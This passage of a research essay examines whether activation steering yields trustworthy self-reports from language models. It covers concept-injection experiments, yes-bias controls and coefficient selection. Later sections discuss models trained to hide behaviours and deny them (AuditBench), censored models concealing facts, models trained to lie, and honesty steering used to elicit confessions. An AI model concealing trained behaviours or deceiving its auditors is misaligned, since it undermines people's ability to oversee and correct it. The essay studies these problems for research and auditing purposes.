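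Another way to test the source of the name is to switch steering off before the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied the injection, but its intermediate layers contained information about whether one had occurred and which concept it was. Giving the model an accurate explanation of how language models might introspect raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald accept that information about the concept persists after steering stops, but argue that the model may not be recognising it as a fact about its own state.

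### Does steering just make the model say "yes"?

On the content-agnostic account, the model at least detects the injection. But if steering makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, its claim to have detected the injection is also made up.

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, raised this objection to Lindsey's experiment after running a control on the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small. Godet asked the steered model whether it detected an injected thought, and also whether it believed that 1+1=3. As the steering coefficient increased, the logit of "yes" rose relative to the logit of "no" for both questions. Godet explains that the difference between the two logits is about zero on average, so any large disturbance tends to move a confident "no" towards even odds.

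Counting the answers can hide this. Suppose "yes" starts 4 logits behind "no" on the question about injected thoughts and 8 behind on the arithmetic question, and steering adds 5 to both:

| Question | "Yes" without steering | "Yes" with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 1.8% | 73% |
| Does 1+1=3? | 0.03% | 4.7% |

Over a certain range of steering strengths, the model appears to detect injections while still answering arithmetic questions correctly, but steering has affected its answers to both kinds of question in the same way. Godet found such a range in Mistral, at a coefficient of about 6.

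vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, later reported faint signs of detection in the logits of a Qwen model that seemed unable to introspect. Godet raised the same objection to this result, and the researcher replied that the confusion depends on scale. At a coefficient of 500, the Qwen model said "yes" half the time to control questions too, but at 20, the coefficient used in the experiment, the controls barely moved. The experiment also stopped steering before the model answered, which reduces the noise. And when the prompt gave the wrong location for the injection, the shift towards "yes" was only half as large. General confusion should not depend on whether the prompt describes the injection correctly.

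The results of later studies differ roughly by model. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that a bias towards answering "yes" explained all the apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. With their strongest injection at the first layer, detection accuracy seemed to reach 97.3%. But steering raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the injection question and by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater unaided. The 97.3% also counts any shift towards "yes" as a detection. Since "yes" started 3.96 logits behind "no", the model would on average still have answered "no".

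*Introspection or entropy?* (2026) extends the test to 14 open models. On average, steering shifted answers to the injection question no further towards "yes" than answers to the factual questions. But results varied widely between models, from 4.14 logits in favour of detection in a small Qwen model to 2.83 against it in a larger one. The average also combines many layers and strengths, so an effect that appears only in a narrow range may not show up in it.

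The same study tests more directly whether models can identify the injected concept. It injects either "oceans" or "masquerades" and asks in both cases whether the model detects a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer "yes" when "oceans" was injected. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's account, although steering stayed on during the answers and may have masked a weak signal.

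Yes-bias seems to be an incomplete explanation for larger models. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 unrelated control questions, such as "Are you a human?", with 750 steered trials per question in each model. When steered, Qwen rarely said "yes" more than 3% of the time to questions it answered "no" without steering. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%, which seems related to the apples. At most layers, steering shifted answers to the control questions toward "no".

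*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests the idea using the internals of Gemma 3 27B. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the vector from the first concept to the second and its exact reverse both triggered detection, which should not happen if a vector triggered detection only by pointing in a "yes" direction. Removing the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" also did not meaningfully change detection. Gemma still reported injections when the prompt let it talk about any concept after saying "no", so its reports don't seem to be merely a way to mention the concept.

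A test without a yes-or-no question avoids the bias toward answering yes. In a follow-up, *Introspection via localization*, Godet injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one. Gemma 3 27B was right 98% of the time for injections at layer 18, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy in this kind of test rose with steering strength up to a point, then fell. Godet came to accept that the models were sensitive to the injection.

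The model may still not be introspecting. When a commenter asked Qwen 2.5 14B which of the five sentences was the most abstract, it picked the injected sentence at least as accurately as when asked which one had been injected. The injection may change how the model processes the sentence, and the model may then choose the sentence that stands out. But when Godet asked the model which sentence it preferred, it picked the injected one no more often than chance, so the effect depends on the question.

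### Feeling hands and watching a cow

Unrelated questions may be too easy a control. Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions that copied the format of the injection experiment but whose correct answer was no. For instance, they told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said "yes" in 29% of coherent answers. They asked similar questions about visual images, touch, and seeing the user's face through a camera.

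One control used a prompt in which Donald Trump would inject a thought into a cow's mind on half of the trials, followed by a question about whether he was doing so. Without steering, Qwen's answer was always "no". With steering at layer 30 and strength 6, 16.3% of its answers were "yes".

Without this framing, the steered model said "yes" to "Do you have a physical form?" in only 0.4% of trials. The comparison is rough, because that figure covers more layers and strengths and only ten concepts, but it suggests that steering makes the model more likely to accept an unusual possibility that the prompt has just described. Interviews about feelings often suggest such possibilities, so they may be especially likely to produce this kind of invention.

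At the same layers, Qwen reported real injections in about 30% to 60% of trials, always more often than it accepted the false claims. Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as evidence of genuine detection. This is reasonable evidence, but a language model can also more plausibly claim to have an injected thought than to have hands, and that alone could explain some of the difference.

An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim than the current one. It argued that the models had direct access to their own states, because in some layers a steered model reported injections in itself much more often than in another model. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When the researchers made the prompt about the model itself equally long, reports in the early layers fell to similar levels. When both prompts were short, the model still reported injections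 in itself more often at many settings, but the gap was smaller.

### Is "an injected thought" also a guess?

The prompt in these experiments tells the model that someone may have injected a thought. A model that detects something unusual might just repeat the prompt's explanation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this by using text instead of steering to create something unusual. In their "gaslight" condition, they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

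When the only options were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B rarely reported injections on ordinary trials and detected a fair share of the real ones. But they also often classified the gaslight prompts as injections. This alone is only weak evidence against them, since an injection was the closest available answer. So Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. With three options, Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had done fairly well with two options, also failed.

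Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They add that even perfect accuracy would not prove that a model monitors its own states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length could detect interventions reliably without representing anything about itself. They also acknowledge that failing the three-way test does not rule out introspection, because a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from.

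This result extends the content-agnostic account. The model may be guessing the cause of the disturbance as well as its content, and taking the cause from the prompt.

### When steering seems to improve self-knowledge

"I don't know who that is" is also a self-report, and researchers would like models to give that answer when it is true. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish people and things the model has learned about from those it hasn't. Vicentino wanted to use these features to make the model better at judging when to refuse to answer.

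Steering the best single feature had no effect on this. Switching off 200 features together had a large one, between 4 and 8 standard deviations from the effect of switching off 200 random features. Many studies would treat that as success. Vicentino then had Claude check whether the answers were right. For people and things the model supposedly knew, these were the results:

| | Before | After |
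|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect answers | 62% | 77% |
| Everything else | 30% | 23% |

If "everything else" means refusals, the intervention induced hallucination, because the model became more willing to answer but was now always wrong. The random control showed that these particular features mattered, but it could not show whether they made the model better informed or just more likely to make things up.

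### The comparison with people

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little access to the causes of their own behaviour and make up plausible explanations afterwards. In one of their studies, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to their own results, in which a model seems to detect a real disturbance and then makes up its content.

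Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the stockings experiment. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in Claude Opus 4.1's response, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected "bread" into its activations from before that word, it more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. In one case, it then withdrew its reason as bizarre.

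In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), six models that write out their reasoning before they answer showed a related effect. They invented support for an injected belief about what the user had asked for. The user requested a haiku on one topic, and the experiment injected a different topic that never appeared in the prompt, then checked which one the model wrote about.

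The model's apple answers resemble human confabulation less closely. The shoppers made a sensible guess about why someone might choose a pair of stockings, and an onlooker might well have guessed the same, but nothing in the injection experiment would lead an onlooker to suggest an apple.

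## Is there a strength at which steered self-reports can be trusted?

A few narrow kinds of self-report can be trusted at some steering strengths. After researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B, its claims to have detected an injected thought were usually right at a moderate strength, although it usually named the wrong thought. Nobody has established a trustworthy strength for reports about feelings or consciousness, because nobody can check the answers.

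### Changed, coherent and accurate answers

Papers on steering often describe a single working range of coefficients. There are really three ranges, and they need not coincide:

| Range of coefficients | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Steering changes the answers | A difference from unsteered answers to the same questions, larger than random vectors of the same length produce |
| The answers stay coherent | Readable, on-topic answers about as often as without steering, by more than one measure |
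| The answers are accurate | Agreement with the truth in cases where researchers know it and where it differs from case to case |

Researchers can measure change and coherence from the answers alone. To measure accuracy, they also need to know what is true of the model, because the same answer can be right for one model and wrong for another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues define the "sweet spot" as the steering coefficients at which a model favours the target tokens but its probabilities have not yet collapsed onto a few of them. This definition covers only change and coherence, so a model could give fluent but false answers throughout the sweet spot.

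Suppose training has taught two models to deny a hidden trait that only one of them has. The log-odds of claiming the trait are −3 in the model that has it and −7 in the model that doesn't. Steering adds the same amount to both log-odds, as in the additive formula of Bigelow and colleagues.

| Added to the log-odds | Model with the trait admits it | Model without the trait admits it | Difference |
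|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 5 points |
| 3 | 50% | 2% | 48 points |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| 7 | 98% | 50% | 48 points |
| 10 | 99.9% | 95% | 5 points |

This is about the best case for steering. The trained denial hides a real difference between the models, moderate steering exposes it, and stronger steering hides it again by making both models report the trait. But a researcher who has a single model, and doesn't know whether it has the trait, sees only one column. A model that reports the trait half the time could have it and be steered at strength 3, or lack it and be steered at strength 7, and its answers could be fluent in either case. The researcher needs models both with and without the trait to find out that 5 is the most informative strength.

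### How reliable is a report of an injected thought?

Concept injection provides a known truth. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports these rates for Gemma 3 27B at a strength of 2:

| | Standard model | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a thought when there is one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports it and names it correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports a thought when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |

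When the standard model detects an injection, it names the right concept 43% of the time (4.6 / 10.8). With refusal removed, the figure is 38% (24.1 / 63.8).

How far to believe a claim of detection depends on how common injections are. If a share p of the trials contain one, then

share of claims that are correct = p × hit rate / (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

When half the trials contain an injection, about 90% of the altered model's claims to detect one are correct (0.638 / (0.638 + 0.073)). Only 34% of its claims were right about both the injection and its content. The standard model raised no false alarms, so all its claims were correct, but it made few.

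So at some steering strengths, a model can reliably report that something is there but not what it is. With 500 concepts in the study, the model names the right one far more often than chance would predict, but it still names a wrong one more often. Even when the name is right, the steering itself may have caused the model to say it.

Denials are much less trustworthy. The standard model answers "no" on every trial without an injection and on 89% of trials with one. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, a "no" is correct 53% of the time, barely above chance. Removing refusal raises that figure to 72%.

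The 90% figure also depends on half the trials containing an injection. If one trial in ten contains one, only 49% of the altered model's claims are correct, and if one in a hundred does, only 8% are. Someone who asks a steered model about its feelings can't do this calculation, because they don't know the hit rate, the false-alarm rate or how common feelings are in such models.

### Tests on models with a known secret

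Researchers can also establish ground truth by training a behaviour into a model. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) did this with several versions of Qwen3-14B, including one that replies in French whenever the prompt contains a secret token. They wanted the models to describe such behaviours when asked general questions about themselves.

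To steer the French-speaking model, they took its average activations on its training prompts and subtracted its average on neutral prompts. They also trained an adapter to keep the model's activations aligned with the same direction while it described itself. Each method produced five answers to each of 100 questions:

| Method | Questions with at least one correct report in English | Correct reports, share of all answers | Answers in French |
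|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, layer 22, coefficient 1.5 | 8% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Steering, layer 28, coefficient 3 | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| The same, with a coherence cap | 2% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Trained adapter | 89% | 57% | 2.6% |

At a coefficient of 3, the model displayed the behaviour while denying it. In one answer, it said in French that it had no unusual characteristics. The cap pushes an activation back whenever it falls too low along a direction associated with coherent English. With the cap, the model answered in English again but still did not report the behaviour.

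Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested whether the adapter's reports change as the model's behaviour changes. They trained a new adapter at each of five stages of the model's French training. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report when the model had learned little or none of the behaviour, and more than 50% did once it had learned most of it. This is good evidence of accuracy, because the method stayed the same while the model's behaviour changed. They did not run the same test on steering.

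A smaller experiment shows how a coherent dose can remove true reports. The researchers used three other models with known behaviours:

- One had learned to answer numbers with the names of former German cities, and had begun to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history.
- One had learned to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, and had begun to give other harmful advice.
- One had learned to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods.

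For each model, they measured how this training had changed its activations on neutral prompts. They then added that change at all 40 layers with a coefficient of 0.5, the largest that kept the text coherent, and asked the model 12 questions. With steering, the German-history model reported correctly on three more questions, the poison model on seven fewer, and the lying model on one fewer.

The researchers looked for traces of the behaviour in these vectors. The German-history vector promoted words such as "Germany" and "Deutschland", while the poison model's vector promoted "Here" and "Sure", but no words about recipes or poison. So a vector with no obvious connection to the secret removed correct reports on more than half of the questions. They did not test random vectors here, so any vector of that size might have had the same effect.

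Steering can also produce false self-reports. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. When it could also see answers steered towards honesty, this fell to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these. Another steering vector, built by contrasting answer openings that invite a confession with ordinary ones, worked better and beat ordinary questioning on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

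Facts that a model has learned to suppress offer a similar test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and scored the answers against more than 1,500 verified facts. They chose the steering layer and strength on ten other questions. Steering was not among the most reliable ways to get true answers. Three methods that leave the activations alone were more reliable:

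- showing the model examples of truthful answers
- training it on honest answers about unrelated subjects
- having it continue plain text without the chat format

No method removed all the false answers. But when simply asked to judge whether their own answers were false, the censored models did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

Researchers need to check the ground truth for a self-report even when they have trained it into the model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If such a model has come to believe its trained answer, a test that scores this answer as a lie will give misleading results.

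### How to choose a coefficient and defend it

These results suggest a procedure:

1. **Fix everything except the coefficient.** This includes the vector, the layer, the tokens that receive it and the wording of the questions. Record the relative dose as well as the coefficient.
2. **Find where the output degenerates.** Use the self-report questions themselves, raise the coefficient in small steps on both sides of zero, and apply at least two measures of coherence with cut-offs chosen beforehand.
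3. **Choose the value on separate questions with known answers.** Score false reports as well as true ones.
4. **Run that value on the questions of interest.** Include random vectors of the same length, and mix in new questions with known answers.
5. **Publish the whole curve.** Give the results at every coefficient tested, including zero, with the number of garbled answers at each.

The chosen coefficient needs to be tested on separate questions because the best of many results is partly luck. If steering has no effect, the model makes some claim in 10% of its answers, and a researcher collects 50 answers at each of ten coefficients, the highest of the ten rates will average about 17%. On new questions, the coefficient that produced it will average about 10%.

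In a real example, Kutsyk and Zieliński compared 162 settings on 12 questions, starting each answer for the model with words such as "Yes. Sometimes I respond in". The best setting, which used the cap, gave 3 correct reports in 36 answers, and the layer-22 setting gave 2. On the 100 main questions, which didn't use these openings, the cap setting gave correct reports in only 0.4% of answers, and the layer-22 setting in 3.6%. The missing openings may explain much of the change, but a lead of one answer was too small to justify choosing one setting over the other.

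One random vector is too few. If k out of R random vectors change the answers at least as much as the steering vector does, the usual estimate of the chance that a random direction would do as well is

p = (k + 1) / (R + 1)

A comparison with one random vector can't give a p-value below 50%, and reaching 5% takes 19 random vectors. When steering covers several layers, the random vectors should also be related to each other in the same way as the originals. Kutsyk and Zieliński ensured this by applying the same random rotation to the vectors at every layer, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. An adapter trained on the rotated vectors gave no correct reports in 500 answers, compared with 83 for an adapter trained on the real vectors. The same method would work for steering.

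Random vectors test whether the direction matters, but a vector that makes the model say "yes" to everything would pass that test. So the procedure also needs questions with known answers, some "yes" and some "no". If a model makes no errors on n such questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is about 10% for 30 questions and 1% for 300.

These questions should also resemble the real interview as closely as possible. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma produced no false alarms under three versions of the injection prompt. It produced more, and detected fewer real injections, when the prompt described injected thoughts as "on the tip of your tongue" or did not mention injection at all. It also produced false reports when the exchange was recast as a story or as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob. The steering strength was the same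 throughout, so an error rate measured with one prompt does not carry over to another.

### Does one coefficient suit every question?

One objection to this procedure is that no single steering strength is best. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for their simplified model that the coefficient at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, and they suggest adapting the strength to each prompt. Results also differed between concepts in one grid search on Gemma 3 27B. Almost every setting that clearly steered the model towards "garlic" also led it to report the injection more than 90% of the time, but one setting for "silk" clearly affected the text without producing any reports of an injection.

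The variation between prompts is manageable. A fixed coefficient may not be the best for a particular question, but researchers can measure its average error rate over questions of the kind tested. They can also set the strength for each prompt by a rule that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself, such as using 80% of the strength at which answers to that prompt start to degenerate.

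The variation between concepts is a more serious problem. A low error rate for "garlic" does not imply a low error rate for "pain", and nobody has questions about a model's pain whose answers are known. The procedure can show that a pain vector has a specific effect and leaves the text coherent, but I don't see how it could show that the resulting reports are true.

Another objection is that researchers will choose the steering strength that seems most revealing, which may just be the one at which the model admits more. Sheshadri and colleagues tested nine coefficients from 0 to 2 on 12 development models. A grader, given each model's hidden behaviour, judged whether the answers were strong evidence of it. Higher coefficients produced more such evidence but less coherent text, and the researchers chose 0.75 for honesty steering. This selection method did not penalise false confessions, which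 then misled the investigator in the full test.

Separate development models protect against luck but not against this bias. If admissions keep rising with the coefficient, a rule that rewards them will choose the highest coherent dose for an innocent model as well. A better rule maximises the difference between two rates:

hit rate − false-alarm rate

In the example with the hidden trait, this rule gives a steering strength of 5, where the difference is 76 points. Counting admissions alone gives a strength of 10, where the difference is only 5 points. The rule would be easy to apply to models like those in AuditBench. A researcher could ask each model about all 14 behaviours, and "yes" should be the right answer for only one of them, apart from any quirks the original model already had.

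### Steering to a target instead of adding a fixed amount

Some methods try to widen the coherent range by steering only the tokens that seem to need it. Herbster and colleagues compared ordinary steering with two methods of this kind. They trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers by their activations. For each token, they calculated its projection ρ, which is how far its activation lies along the honesty direction, and compared it with the classifier's boundary m. Tokens on the honest side stay as they are. For the others, the methods change the projection as follows:

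- target method: new projection = s
- mirror method: new projection = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

Here s is a chosen target on the honest side. With α equal to 1, the mirror method moves a token as far beyond the boundary as it was short of it. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is 4, and ordinary steering adds 5:

| Original projection | Fixed amount | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
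| −0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The fixed method pushes the already honest token further than any other. The mirror method changes the borderline token only slightly.

These experiments are useful here because they measured honesty as well as coherence. In the test with a past mistake and an instruction to deflect, the models scored as follows at the chosen settings, with 100 as the maximum:

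| | No steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, coherence | 94 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, coherence | 94 | 93 | 92 | 93 |

All three methods made the models more honest, but the newer ones improved honesty no more than ordinary steering did, and they did clearly worse on Qwen. The mirror method's main advantage was that it preserved more of the model's general ability. On the MMLU exam, Llama scored 82.2% without steering, 78.9% with the mirror method, 65.8% with the target method, and about 69% with a fixed amount of steering.

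Herbster and colleagues correctly add that the newer methods work over a wider range of coefficients, but these coefficients are not comparable with those of ordinary steering. Doubling the coefficient in ordinary steering doubles the push, whereas in the newer methods the activations moved only slightly further as the coefficient rose. Part of the wider range therefore comes from the coefficient having less effect. For the target method, the best coefficient for honesty was 36, the highest they tried, which places the target 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers. These standard deviations are for averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do, but the method is still hardly returning activations to their normal place.

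The rise in honesty is also weak evidence of introspection, because the model could read the truth in its own prompt and only had to stop hiding it. When the researchers steered the answer but not the prompt, honesty on Llama reached only 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deflect before the answer begins.

Their strongest evidence about a model's own trained behaviour comes from some of the AuditBench models. The investigator found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs with the target or mirror method, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with AuditBench's own honesty steering. Such a large improvement would be hard to achieve if most of the confessions were false.

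But the new tool also used a different honesty vector, which Herbster and colleagues did not test with a fixed coefficient, so the improvement may come from the vector rather than the steering method. They also don't report a rate of false confessions. The models had learned their behaviours from documents describing those behaviours, which makes the behaviours easier to expose. On the same models, Sheshadri and colleagues reached 83% to 87% without steering, by having the models continue many varied plain-text passages.

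Another way to limit the damage is to spread the steering across layers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) weights the strength across layers by a bell-shaped curve and evaluates seven models on MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. That separation is important because a test of general accuracy can't distinguish a model that lies from one that doesn't know.

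### Who else is steering?

A model might pass every test in the procedure and still not be reporting on the concept the researcher intended. For example, Lindsey's vector for "bread" pushes the model towards "bread" and away from the 100 comparison words, so those words also affect the steering.

A researcher could test whether a steered report counts as evidence by replacing the comparison words with a different set. If the model no longer reports "bread", its earlier report depended partly on the first set. Even if it still reports "bread", it may be responding to something all the sets have in common.

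Some algebra shows what this argument can explain. Let h(w) be the activation for word w, and let A and B be the average activations for two sets of comparison words. The two vectors for w, h(w) − A and h(w) − B, differ by B − A. This difference is the same for every word, so it can't explain why a model says "bread" after one injection and "garlic" after another. It could more easily explain why the model claims to notice anything.

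Replacing one random set of comparison words with another should change the concept vector only slightly. If a typical word's activation lies a distance s from the overall average, the averages of two random sets of 100 words will differ by about s × √(2/100), or 0.14s. The concept vector is about s long, so the old and new vectors would have a cosine of about 0.99. A deliberately different set, such as words for emotions, could change the vector much more.

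*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also provides evidence against the idea that the comparison words alone cause detection. The concept vectors shared a baseline, but Gemma detected some concepts far more often than others. Steering with the difference between two concept vectors, which cancels the baseline, could still trigger detection. Repeating the main experiment with several sets of comparison words would test the idea more directly and take little effort.

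The argument is more damaging for honesty vectors. Casademunt and colleagues describe one made from a single pair of answers by a model instructed to deceive. The model admits its deceptive intent in one answer and denies it in the other, so the resulting vector may equally represent honesty or admitting to something. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the same earlier work for their honesty vector, and if they used similar pairs, we would expect it to produce false confessions.

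Herbster and colleagues' training scenarios have the same weakness, because in every one the model has done something wrong and the honest answer is an admission. But the vector also raised Llama's honesty on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. MASK includes questions about ordinary facts, so the vector must do more than make the model confess.

A researcher could separate honesty from a tendency to admit things by building a second vector from cases where the honest answer is a denial, such as an innocent model resisting pressure to confess. If the model claims to have feelings under one vector and denies them under the other, its answers depend on the examples the researcher used to build each vector.
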